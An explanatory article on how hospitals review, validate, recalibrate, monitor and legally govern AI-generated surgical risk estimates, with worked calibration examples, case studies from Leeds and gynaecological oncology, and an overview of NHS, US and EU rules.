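# Clinical governance and human review of AI-generated surgical risk estimates

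## What an AI surgical risk estimate is and who reviews it

An AI surgical risk estimate gives the probability that a patient will have a particular outcome after an operation, or places the patient in a risk group such as "high". A machine-learning model or a language model produces it, usually before surgery. Typical outcomes are death within 30 days and serious complications such as pneumonia, a heart attack or kidney failure. Older methods include the ASA class, an anaesthetist's five- or six-point grading of a patient's general health that dates from 1941. Surgeons have also had risk calculators, which turn a few entered facts into a probability, since the early 1990s. Newer models can take their inputs directly from the electronic health record, so they can produce an estimate for every patient on a list even if nobody requested one.

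About 11 million people a year have surgery in the NHS. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England and Wales, classes 15% of them as high-risk, and these patients suffer most of the preventable complications and deaths. NICE's quality standard *Perioperative care in adults* (July 2026) therefore calls for every adult to have a risk assessment with a validated tool before surgery. It also calls for clinical judgement to complement the tool, because no tool is fully accurate and many leave out frailty (a reduced reserve for recovering from stress), disability and deprivation.

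### From referral to the operating theatre

In a hypothetical case, a GP refers a 78-year-old woman with a bowel tumour to an English hospital. The referral should include her long-term conditions, her medicines and recent results such as her haemoglobin. In practice, some of this information does not reach the hospital because computer systems are poorly connected, so any later risk estimate may be based on an incomplete record.

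The first estimate can come very early. NHS England (2025) tells hospitals to screen patients for risk when they first contemplate surgery if possible, and at the latest soon after they join a waiting list. University Hospital Southampton piloted an online questionnaire that sorts patients into three groups. Low-risk patients are fit to proceed and can come in at short notice, intermediate patients need some treatment first, and high-risk patients go early to a special clinic and to prehabilitation, meaning exercise, nutrition and medical treatment before surgery. A similar tool at Guy's and St Thomas' in London classes patients as low or medium/high complexity to guide triage (Health Innovation Network, *Evaluation of the Digital Early Screening Tool on the GSTT Perioperative Pathway*, 2026). Simple rules can produce groups like these as easily as machine learning can.

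The first person to see the result may be a perioperative care co-ordinator, whose role is non-clinical. NHS England lets co-ordinators gather the questionnaire and the scores into a template, but registered professionals must supervise the sorting, and co-ordinators may not make clinical decisions alone. A nurse in the preoperative clinic then sees the patient. If her risk looks high, an anaesthetist also sees her, and at her age a geriatrician may too. The geriatrician can carry out a comprehensive geriatric assessment, a structured review of her illnesses, function, cognition, mood and circumstances that leads to a care plan.

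These senior clinicians approve the plan for improving her health, refer her for enhanced or critical care after the operation, and lead the discussion with her, the surgeon and the wider multidisciplinary team (MDT), the specialists who meet to agree her treatment. NICE says this discussion can lead to going ahead as planned, modifying the procedure, or considering a non-surgical option. The estimate also affects the date of her operation. Hospitals should give her a date only after a preliminary risk assessment and confirmation that she is ready. If she is not, a senior clinician decides whether she stays on the list while she prepares. This matters administratively because about a third of on-the-day cancellations happen for clinical reasons, such as a patient being unfit for the anaesthetic.

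Clinicians then share the estimate with the patient as part of consent. NICE wants them to explain the findings before anyone decides to proceed, and to recognise that the patient may weigh the risks differently from her doctors. *Development of a machine learning-derived model to predict unplanned ICU admissions* (2025) argues that patients should also know when an algorithm has influenced their care, for instance the allocation of an intensive care bed.

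A surgical risk estimate is mostly used before the patient enters theatre, though estimates can also be made later. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* (2026) describes two kinds of model built from the records of 35,702 adults at three hospitals. One kind uses only preoperative facts, and the other adds seven measurements from during and just after the operation. An estimate from the second kind might guide monitoring on the ward, but it comes too late for the decision to operate. A reviewer therefore needs to know which facts a model uses and when they become available.

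### Calculators, record-fed models and language models

The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) is a conventional risk calculator. A clinician enters six facts about the patient and the operation, among them age, ASA class and urgency, and receives a probability of death within 30 days. Its developers fitted it to more than 16,000 patients in UK hospitals by logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight and adds the weights up:

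log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₆x₆

Here p is the probability of death, the x's are the entered facts and the b's are the weights. Anyone with the weights can redo the sum by hand and see which fact affected the result most. A 2020 version adds the clinician's estimate as an input.

Machine-learning models do not give each risk factor a fixed weight. A random forest, for example, averages the answers of many decision trees, so anaemia can count for more in one kind of patient than in another. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center runs an automated model on its own records. Mahajan, Esper and colleagues built and tested it on data from 1,477,561 surgical patients, using only information available before surgery (*Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model*, 2023). According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the hospital group had by then used it to evaluate 206,000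 patients in practice. Such models are attractive partly because nobody has to enter data by hand and partly because they can use more information. The cardiothoracic article *Beyond EuroSCORE II* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a moderate conventional score whose nutrition is worsening and who keeps returning to hospital. A model that uses the patient's records could detect that pattern.

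The best-known American tool falls between these two types because it uses AI to estimate risk but relies on a form that somebody fills in by hand. The American College of Surgeons (ACS) built this tool, the NSQIP calculator, from over 5 million operations at 874 hospitals, and the user enters 20 facts and the planned procedure. Cohen, Liu and colleagues, who work for ACS, report in *The Accuracy of the NSQIP Universal Surgical Risk Calculator* (2023) that the calculator has moved from logistic regression to gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before. Many papers still call it a traditional statistical tool, which it was before that change. ACS forbids anyone to automate the calculator or build it into a health record.

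Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can in principle read the letters, clinic notes and anaesthetists' free-text remarks that the other tools mostly ignore. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) summarises one test in which a large language model predicted outcomes from electronic health records. Its performance was moderate to strong on yes-or-no outcomes such as intensive care admission and death in hospital, and worse on length of stay. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are now of limited use. However, nothing about how a language model is built ensures that 8 in 100 patients will die among those it gives an 8% risk of death, and only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether that is the case.

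Machine-learning tools are still uncommon in everyday surgical care. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* (2026), a review of the field, found that few predictive models had reached routine practice and that most of those in use were statistical. It counts NSQIP as a statistical model, which somewhat understates machine learning's share.

### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

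Discrimination and calibration both matter in a risk model, and a model can have one without the other. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about four of every 100 patients given a 4% risk die.

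Suppose 1,000 people have surgery and 38 die. Model A's probabilities match the death rates exactly. Model B is the same model with every probability doubled.

| Patients | Deaths | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | 1% | 2% |
| 300 | 12 | 4% | 8% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 40% |

Doubling the predicted risks doesn't change the order of the patients, so both models have an AUROC of 0.80. But Model B predicts 76 deaths where 38 occur. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), reflects this error. Lower scores are better, and Model A scores 0.033 while Model B scores 0.038. Predicting a 3.8% risk for all 1,000 patients would score 0.037, so on this measure Model B is slightly worse than no model, even though it ranks patients well.

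If the hospital sends everyone with an estimated risk of 5% or more to a consultant-led clinic, 100 people go under Model A and 400 under Model B. The 400 include the 78-year-old with the bowel tumour, whose true risk is 4%. They also include 32 of the patients who will die, compared with 20 under Model A. The hospital could have reached the same 32 with Model A by lowering its threshold to 4%, and it would then have known what risk level it was choosing and how many clinic slots it would need. If the clinic took the riskiest tenth of patients instead, the same people would be sent under either model, and Model B's doubling of the risks would do no harm there. It would still do harm in the consent conversation, where the 78-year-old would be told her risk was 8%.

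Thresholds also create risk groups, which are easier to act on than percentages but less informative. With a threshold of 5%, patients with estimated risks of 4.9% and 5.1% are in different groups, while patients at 5.1% and 40% are in the same group. A reviewer who sees only the label "high" cannot tell whether a patient's estimated risk is 5.1% or 40%.

EuroSCORE, a risk calculator for heart surgery, was close to Model B. It came to predict more than twice as many deaths as occurred, because patients and practice had changed since its development. Bedford and colleagues call this calibration drift, and EuroSCORE's developers replaced it with EuroSCORE II. SORT has also drifted towards predicting too many deaths. A model's predictions can also be too extreme even when they are right on average. For example, it may predict near-certain death for a group of patients of whom a quarter survive.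 Recalibration corrects such errors by adjusting the probabilities to fit local outcome rates. The simplest form re-estimates only the baseline term, b₀ in the formula above, and does not change how the model ranks patients.

Researchers have paid far more attention to how well these tools rank patients by risk than to calibration. Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 190 machine-learning studies published up to June 2023 and found that only 39 reported calibration. This is a serious gap because people read the output of these tools as a percentage.

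A high AUROC also needs careful interpretation. The Pittsburgh model's AUROC for death was 0.956 in patients followed prospectively across all kinds of surgery. Much of that comes from distinguishing very dangerous operations from very safe ones, which any surgeon can do. Cohen and colleagues note that the NSQIP calculator's AUROC falls steadily as the group narrows from all operations to colectomy alone, and the colectomy figure is the more relevant one for a clinician assessing a colectomy patient. Within six specific operations, the calculator's average AUROC over 13 outcomes was 0.698, though most of those outcomes were complications, which are harder to predict than death.

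Another difficulty is that when deaths are very rare, most of the alarms any tool raises are false. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) tested a random forest that ran live in one hospital's record system to predict death in hospital. The model reached an AUROC of 0.874, against 0.814 for the ASA class alone. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged patients go on to die, was nearly the same for both, at 0.111 for the model and 0.103 for the ASA class.

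### Why a probability is not a decision

Even if the 4% is exactly right, it does not settle whether the woman should have the operation. A 4% risk of death may be well worth taking for someone whose tumour will otherwise block the bowel, but probably not for someone with a painless hernia. The decision depends on how the outcomes with surgery compare with those without it, over years as well as weeks, and on what she cares about. For example, someone who dreads a nursing home more than death may refuse surgery even if the risk of dying is 1%.

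A surgical risk model covers only the surgical side of that comparison. ACS states that its estimates come from patients who had an operation similar to the planned one, and the calculator stops at 30 days because its database does. The data don't include people who declined surgery or whose surgeons advised against it. The model therefore cannot estimate how long this patient would live with her tumour left in place, or with a stent or chemotherapy instead, so the MDT has to get that information from another source.

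The missing patients can also distort the model's estimates for people who do have surgery. Surgeons turn down some frail people for reasons that no database field records, such as how they looked walking into the room. The 78-year-olds who remain in the data therefore tend to be sturdier than their diagnoses suggest, and a frail woman with the same diagnoses may get an estimate that is too low. The estimate can also be too low if past patients like her survived because they went to intensive care. If the hospital then denies her an intensive care bed because her estimate is low, she loses the care that helped those patients survive.

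A high risk estimate also does not show who will benefit from intervention. A patient with a 20% risk because of advanced heart failure may benefit little from six weeks of exercise, while a patient with a 6% risk and untreated anaemia may benefit a lot from having the anaemia treated. Without further evidence, a model that predicts outcomes cannot be assumed to predict how treatment would change them.

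### Review, override and what can be wrong

Review is a check of an estimate by a clinician or team before it affects care. An override is a recorded decision to assign the patient a different risk than the model did, or to act differently than its output suggests. For example, an anaesthetist may accept the model's 4% estimate but still book a critical care bed, even though 4% is below the usual threshold, because the patient lives alone and has twice recovered slowly from an anaesthetic. An independent estimate is the clinician's own figure, written down before seeing the model's. Without one, it is hard to tell later whether the reviewer agreed with the model's figure or merely followed it.

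Software can make it easier for surgeons to raise a risk estimate than to lower it. The NSQIP calculator has a button for surgeons who know of a risk factor the calculator doesn't include. According to ACS's *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions*, the button raises every predicted risk by one or two standard deviations. The calculator has no setting for lowering them, so a surgeon who thinks the estimate is too high has to record that somewhere else.

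An estimate that looks wrong may be based on incorrect data. If the user does not know whether the patient has heart failure, the NSQIP calculator lets them leave the field at its default, usually "No". If the patient does have heart failure, the calculator will then return an estimate for a healthier patient. Someone who notices the error can fix it by correcting the entry and running the calculation again.

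Even with perfect data, the model may be wrong, as EuroSCORE was, or may fit some operations and not others. Wale, Ayres and colleagues, in *Preoperative risk prediction tools that predict morbidity risk in adults undergoing surgery* (2025), mapped 118 studies of tools in use in Wales and found no tool that predicted complications adequately in every surgical specialty. A clinician reviewing one patient can seldom detect such errors, because a 4% estimated risk of death is consistent with the patient either living or dying. The errors show up across hundreds of outcomes, which the hospital has to collect.

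A team can misuse a risk estimate even when the data are correct and the model is sound. The team might use a tool intended for planned surgery in an emergency, or treat a low 30-day risk as proof that an operation is worthwhile. Recalibrating the model will not correct either mistake. NICE warns that an underestimate can lead to too little monitoring, or to surgery where a non-surgical option would have been better, and that an overestimate can lead to needless vigilance and reluctance to operate.

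## Approving a risk model for one hospital and monitoring it

A model that gives accurate probabilities in one hospital can give wrong ones in another, so each hospital has to test a model on its own patients before relying on it. The hospital first defines the intended use and appraises the published evidence. It then runs the model on local patients without showing clinicians the estimates, recalibrates it if necessary, and sets thresholds and the actions linked to them. Next, it names an owner, approves the model and puts it into use. It then monitors the results, and suspends or withdraws the model if they deteriorate.

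### Intended use and the published evidence

The intended use is the maker's statement of which patients, operations and decisions a model is for. A hospital usually needs a narrower statement of its own, such as "adults referred for planned bowel surgery, to decide who sees a consultant anaesthetist, and never to decide who is offered an operation". It can then compare that statement with the data behind the model. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, which describes a model from three Japanese hospitals, excluded emergency and cardiovascular operations, so its results don't show how the model performs for those patients. It also counted patients as having an infection if they received antibiotics for 72 hours or longer after surgery, other than as prevention. Under that definition, a hospital whose surgeons prescribe longer courses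 would record more infections even if its patients were no sicker.

Reviewers usually appraise the evidence with PROBAST, a checklist that covers a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A high risk of bias means the published results may overstate the model's performance. *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine* (Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues, 2024) applied the checklist to 103 machine-learning studies published up to August 2023 and rated 90% of them as having a high or unclear risk of bias. Common faults were too few outcome events for the number of predictors and vague descriptions of participants. Only about 13% of the studies included external validation, a test on data independent of those used to build the model. Only one was a randomised trial, with 68 patients.

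Newer reviews are no more reassuring. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Logistic Regression for Postoperative Mortality Prediction* (Escandón-Villalobos, Elguezabal-Rodelo and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 studies that compared AI with logistic regression in the same abdominal surgery patients. AI raised the AUROC by an average of 0.058 for death within 30 days and 0.051 for death within 90 days. But all 11 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias, often because they lacked external validation. Flexible models fit the quirks of their own data more easily than logistic regression does, so part of this gain may disappear in a new hospital. *From Traditional Risk Factors to Machine Learning Models* (Tsokkou, Konstantinididis and colleagues, 2026) covers colorectal cancer surgery, which the 78-year-old with the bowel tumour would have. It includes 13 studies with 15,105 patients, and none of the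 studies met all the PROBAST criteria. A hospital that insisted on a low risk of bias would have almost no models to choose from, so in practice it has to make up for weak published evidence with its own testing.

### The Leeds models

The most useful British example is from Leeds and Bradford. *Development, external validation and integration into clinical workflow of machine learning models* (Kotzé, Lawton and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built from 151,832 procedures in 110,732 Leeds patients and tested on 97,522 procedures in 67,878 Bradford patients. One predicts whether the anaesthetist will put a patient in ASA class 1–2 or 3–5, and the other predicts death within 30 days. The models use only data that NHS hospitals can retrieve automatically, chiefly the planned procedure, the patient's demographics and the medicines list. The research team, which included staff from the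 software company Aire Logic, then connected the models to Smart PreOp, the company's commercial preoperative assessment system, which fetches the medicines list directly from the GP record.

The ASA model transferred fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.85 in Leeds and 0.81 in Bradford and good calibration in both. At the threshold the team chose, 95% of the Bradford patients it labelled lower-risk were in ASA class 1–2, and it identified 69% of all Bradford patients in class 1–2. The 95% is less impressive given that 82% of the Bradford patients with a recorded ASA class were in class 1–2 anyway. Only 2,437 Bradford patients, under 4% of the total, had an ASA class in the electronic record, and they may not have been typical.

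The mortality model ranked patients similarly well at two hospitals about ten miles apart, with an AUROC of 0.86 in Leeds and 0.87 in Bradford, but it predicted too many deaths in Bradford. Kotzé and colleagues take this result as support for fitting mortality models to each hospital separately.

The study also compared death rates when the model and the anaesthetist disagreed. Among patients the anaesthetist had put in ASA class 1–2, 1.8% died if the model put them in the higher-risk group, against 0.2% if it put them in the lower-risk group, so the model had picked up some risk that the ASA class missed. Among patients in class 3–5 whom the model labelled lower-risk, 2.7% died (52 of 1,933). That is below the 5.1% for patients in the higher-risk group on both assessments, but about 15 times the rate for patients in the lower-risk group on both. The counts imply a looser cut-off than the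 one behind the 95% figure, so a stricter cut-off would label fewer such patients lower-risk. Even so, a hospital that sent everyone with a lower-risk label straight to a fast-track surgical hub would send some of these patients too, so a clinician should review the list first.

The study has no results from live use. The team also did not test whether the models work equally well for men and women or for different ethnic groups.

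### What a validation with seven deaths can establish

External validation is worth little if the test includes very few outcomes. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Gaba, Blyuss and colleagues (2026) present GO SOAR, a calculator for women having surgery for gynaecological cancer. They call it a machine-learning tool, but the final version uses logistic regression, as SORT does, because more complex methods did no better. They built it using data from 1,811 patients in 27 countries. Of these patients, 24 died, which is fewer than two deaths for each of the 16 candidate predictors. They then tested it on 416 patients at ten hospitals in six countries, and seven of those patients died.

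The table compares the full GO SOAR model with four established tools on those 416 patients. POSSUM and P-POSSUM are older British scores that rely heavily on laboratory results. The last column uses a threshold that flags about one in ten survivors.

| Tool | AUROC for death (95% interval) | Deaths predicted (7 occurred) | Deaths flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO SOAR | 0.75 (0.57–0.94) | 5.8 | 4 |
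| POSSUM | 0.85 (0.72–0.99) | 45.5 | 3 |
| P-POSSUM | 0.82 (0.68–0.96) | 14.6 | 3 |
| SORT | 0.77 (0.63–0.91) | 3.0 | 1 |
| NSQIP | 0.69 (0.45–0.93) | 2.1 | 3 |

GO SOAR's interval ranges from slightly better than chance to excellent. Gaba and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the other tools at this threshold, but its lead over three of them is one woman, and their tests found no reliable difference. Seven women died, close to the 5.8 deaths predicted, but the interval around that comparison is compatible with a true death rate from half to two and a half times the predicted rate. GO SOAR's Brier score was 0.0170, slightly worse than the 0.0165 from giving every woman the average risk of 1.7%.

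POSSUM overestimates these patients' risk of death by so much that seven deaths are enough to show it, but seven deaths are too few to show that GO SOAR's estimates are right. The evidence on complications is much firmer because 112 women had at least one. GO SOAR predicted almost exactly that number, with an interval of roughly 20% either way, although its AUROC was only 0.69.

Fernandes, Vidanagamage and colleagues (2026) searched the literature for *Predictive Models of Morbidity and Mortality in Gynaecological Cancer Surgery* in November 2025, before the GO SOAR validation appeared. They rated 20 of 28 studies as having a high risk of bias, found calibration results in only nine, and could not recommend any model for routine use. For deaths, that validation gives little reason to change their conclusion.

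### Testing silently on local patients

In a silent test, the hospital runs the model on live records and stores the estimates where clinicians cannot see them. After 30 days, analysts compare the estimates with the outcomes. Hiding the estimates keeps them from affecting the outcomes. Otherwise, if clinicians gave a patient a critical care bed because of a high estimate and that care saved her life, the model would appear to have overestimated her risk.

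A silent test also exposes faults in the data a model receives. Leeds and Bradford recorded medicines so differently that ordinary text matching paired only one of about 9,000 medicines, and Kotzé and colleagues needed a language-processing model to group them. Well over half of the Leeds patients had no medicines on record, and nobody could tell which of them took none and which had incomplete records. A hospital should check for problems like these before it looks at the AUROC.

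The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) also recommended local testing in joint guidance published in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a product and evaluated relevant biases, and whether local validation is possible.

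### Recalibrating: a worked example

Suppose the silent test covers 2,000 patients. The model's average prediction is 4%, which means 80 deaths, but only 40 patients die, which is 2%. If the model ranks patients well, the hospital can keep it and shift its intercept. The shift is the difference between the observed and predicted risks on the log-odds scale:

shift = ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.04 / 0.96) = −3.89 + 3.18 = −0.71

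A patient whom the model first gave a 10% risk has log-odds of ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20. Adding the shift gives −2.91, and converting back gives:

p = 1 / (1 + e^2.91) = 5.2%

The shift multiplies every patient's odds by 0.49. Low risks fall by about half, from 1% to 0.5%, but high risks fall by a smaller proportion, from 40% to 25%. As a result, the new average is usually slightly above 2%, and statistical software calculates the exact shift needed to bring the predicted deaths down to 40. If 1,200 of the patients had predicted risks of 1%, 600 had 4% and 200 had 22%, the exact shift would be −0.77, and the patient with a 10% predicted risk would have a new risk of 4.9%.

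The new figure is also uncertain because it depends on only 40 deaths. Deaths vary by chance, so a hospital that records 40 in 2,000 patients could have a true death rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 2.7%. For the patient whose risk was originally estimated at 10%, that range gives a recalibrated risk between 3.7% and 6.9%, so clinicians should read the 5.2% as "about 5%".

An intercept shift corrects predictions that are too high or too low across the board. If predictions are also too extreme, the hospital needs a slope as well:

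new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Here a is the intercept correction, and a slope b below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. The Japanese researchers tested each of their three hospitals with a model built at the other two. Pooled slopes for the models that included data from during and after surgery were 0.88 to 0.90, so the predictions were somewhat too extreme. They were also too high overall. The errors differed between hospitals even though all three belong to one medical school, and the researchers want local recalibration before anyone uses the models. *External validation and logistic recalibration of POSSUM and P-POSSUM* (2026) gives an intercept of −0.34 and a slope of 0.843 for death in hospital after liver surgery. Correcting with those values would raise a 1% estimate to 1.5%, leave 10% at 10% and lower 50% to 42%.

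Estimating a slope takes more deaths than estimating an intercept, so a small hospital should usually adjust only the intercept. It should then check the recalibrated model on the next few months of patients, because recalibration forces the predicted total to match the observed total in the original 2,000. If the model ranks local patients badly, neither correction will help and the hospital should reject it.

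### Thresholds and linked actions

Recalibration changes which patients cross a threshold. If the hospital in the example sends patients with an estimated risk of 5% or above to a consultant-led clinic, only those with an original estimate of 9.7% or above now qualify. The hospital has to count these patients and decide whether 5% is still the right cut-off.

Decision curve analysis, which both Kotzé and colleagues and the Japanese researchers used, helps with this choice. It scores a threshold t by its net benefit:

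net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

A true positive here is a flagged patient who dies, a false positive is a flagged patient who survives, and n is the number of patients. A 5% threshold means the hospital would accept 19 unnecessary clinic visits to see one patient who would otherwise die. Model A in the earlier example flagged 100 of 1,000 patients at this threshold, including 20 of the 38 who died. Its net benefit is 0.020 − 0.080 × 0.053 = 0.016. Flagging nobody scores 0 and flagging everybody scores −0.013, so using the model is the best of the three policies. The calculation assumes that the clinic helps the patients it sees.

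Capacity also affects the choice of threshold. Gaba and colleagues chose a strict threshold for GO SOAR because prehabilitation is expensive and scarce, and even then 33 of the 37 women flagged as at high risk of death survived. The hospital should write down what action its threshold triggers. For instance, patients at 5% or above might see a consultant anaesthetist within two weeks, while those below 5% have the usual nurse assessment and the nurse can still refer them.

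### Who approves the model and what they sign

In England, two national standards cover the safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy the software, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. The hospital's clinical safety officer, a registered health professional with safety training, manages the work under DCB0160. This includes keeping two documents up to date, according to *What is DCB0160*, a page by the consultancy 8fold Governance. The hazard log lists what could go wrong and how the hospital controls it. The clinical safety case report, which the officer signs, gives the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a surgical risk model, one hazard might be that a missing medicines list is treated as no medicines, so the estimated risk is too low and the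 patient is not referred to an anaesthetist. The control might be a warning on the screen whenever the list is empty.

A local AI committee, or whichever group approves clinical software, should sign a separate short record, because the safety officer's signature does not establish whether the model is useful or well calibrated. The record should give the exact version of the model, the intended use and exclusions, the silent test results with their intervals, the recalibration, the thresholds and actions, and the limits at which the hospital will suspend the model. It should also name an owner with the authority to switch the model off without waiting for a meeting. Ideally, the owner is a senior anaesthetist or surgeon supported by an analyst.

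The current English standards date from 2018, and Khozam (2025), in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, argues that they suit predictable software with fixed logic and not AI. The argument is strongest for models that keep changing and weaker for a frozen surgical model, which gives the same answer to the same inputs. Even a frozen model's performance can drift, though, and testing before launch will not reveal that. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

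Researchers who surveyed NHS organisations in England concluded that these organisations are "systematically failing to comply" with the safety standards, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a model in use elsewhere in the NHS has a proper safety case.

Guidance for American hospitals is more recent but less binding. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarises recommendations from the Joint Commission and CHAI, including training for each role, requests for vendors' data on bias, and regular bias audits. The Joint Commission now also offers voluntary certification to hospitals that can show they have governance, safeguards and monitoring in place, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

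### Drift and subgroups after going live

The best surgical evidence on drift comes from US veterans' hospitals. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained random forests on operations from 2013, using predictors modelled on the NSQIP calculator's, and followed the models until 2023. The data covered 1.74 million operations. The models predicted death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission, and calibration worsened over time for all three. In a parallel version, an automatic detector triggered recalibration whenever calibration deteriorated. Over ten years, the mortality model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. All three were recalibrated in 2014, the first year after training, so a hospital should not leave its first check to an annual review.

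Some kinds of drift are easier to correct than others. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, in which all risks rise or fall together, from structural drift, in which the weights of individual risk factors change. A new intercept corrects level drift, but structural drift requires refitting the model. The paper's intensive care model showed level drift even though many risk factors had changed in importance, because the changes partly cancelled out. The paper uses Polish intensive care records from 2010 to 2020, so it is only indirect evidence for surgery.

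A model can also drift more for one group of patients than for another. In the veterans' data, the pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The gap in calibration between men and women narrowed over time only because the predictions for men got worse. Recalibration then helped the men more, probably because they made up 91% of the patients, and the gap remained.

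Hospitals should check calibration separately by sex, ethnicity, age group and type of operation, both before launch and after every recalibration. One hospital will seldom have enough deaths to do this well. If 40 of 2,000 patients died, a group that makes up a tenth of the patients and has average risk would have about four deaths. Pooling data from several years or hospitals would help, as would checking a more common outcome such as complications.

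### Monitoring, updates and suspension

Small numbers also make a rise in deaths slow to detect. Suppose the recalibrated model predicts 10 deaths among 500 operations each quarter. Chance alone would produce 18 or more deaths in about 1 of every 70 quarters, so 18 is a reasonable alarm limit. If the true death rate rose by half, from 2% to 3%, the hospital would reach that limit in only 1 of every 4 quarters. Over a full year, the model predicts 40 deaths, and an equally strict limit is 55. The same rise would reach that limit about three times in four.

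The owner therefore needs signals that don't depend on deaths. The average predicted risk, the share of patients above the threshold and the share with missing data can reveal a fault within days. A sudden rise in overrides is also worth investigating. Outside surgery, Davis and colleagues describe a sepsis model that was temporarily shut down because its alerts rose by 43% early in the Covid pandemic.

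When deaths cross the limit, the owner shouldn't recalibrate the model immediately. The cause may be worse care, and raising every predicted risk to match would hide it. Conversely, if high estimates lead to better care and fewer people die, the model will seem to predict too many deaths, and lowering its estimates could mean that later patients don't get that care.

A software update needs as much caution as a new model. Suppliers release updates often, and the hospital has to assess how each one affects patient safety. An update may change the model completely, as the NSQIP calculator's move to gradient boosting did, while the screen looks the same. The simplest safeguard is to run the new version on stored local cases and compare its estimates with the old version's before switching.

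The Joint Commission and CHAI say that monitoring should be based on risk and scaled to the setting, which leaves each hospital to set its own limits. It might write them down like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A data feed fails or changes format | Suspend the model the same day and reassess patients seen since the fault began |
| The supplier changes the model | Keep the old version until the new one passes on local cases |
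| Deaths cross the quarterly or yearly limit | Investigate the data and the care, then decide whether to recalibrate |
| Estimates for one group are clearly too low | Stop using the model for that group |
| The model no longer ranks patients better than ASA class alone | Withdraw it |

While the model is suspended, clinicians need another way to assess risk, such as SORT with their own judgement, and they should know in advance which method to use. The owner should record the reason for the suspension, and the people who approved the model should approve its return.

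## Who is responsible in law and what the patient must be told

As of December 2026, clinicians in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom are responsible for their decisions about each patient, even when they use a model their hospital has approved. This responsibility comes mostly from negligence law and professional rules that are older than AI. Newer laws mainly bind the software's maker and the hospital, and several are changing. The EU has postponed its human-oversight duties for AI in medical devices until August 2028. In the US, a federal requirement for vendors to describe their predictive tools ends on 28 December 2026.

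### European Union

Software that estimates one patient's surgical risk to guide treatment is normally a medical device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether or not it uses machine learning. Rule 11 of the regulation classifies it by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa by default, class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that only suggests who needs a longer clinic appointment could reasonably be placed in class IIa, but that is harder to justify for a tool that helps decide whether to operate. In all three classes, the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, before selling the product. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients can avoid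 this step under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its needs.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, builds on this classification. An AI system that is a medical device and needs assessment by a notified body counts as high-risk, so most commercial AI surgical risk models will be high-risk. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias (accepting a computer's output with too little checking), and disregard or reverse the result. Article 26 requires deployers, here hospitals, to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it and tell the maker if it appears dangerous. Hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,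 training, authority and support.

Authority is the most demanding requirement in that list. A non-clinical co-ordinator who sees the risk groups but is not allowed to change them could not be the overseer. But Article 14 does not require a clinician to check every estimate before it takes effect, so a hospital could comply with a lighter form of review than the one described in the first section.

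None of these duties yet applies to surgical risk models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules to these dates, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late, and by October only one had appeared.

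Many older products will be exempt even in 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without extra obligations unless its design changes significantly. Replacing logistic regression with gradient boosting would presumably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether a hospital's local recalibration would. A more radical proposal would remove AI medical devices from the high-risk rules unless the European Commission later put them back. It was still under negotiation in spring 2026, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, so hospitals should not treat the 2028 duties as certain.

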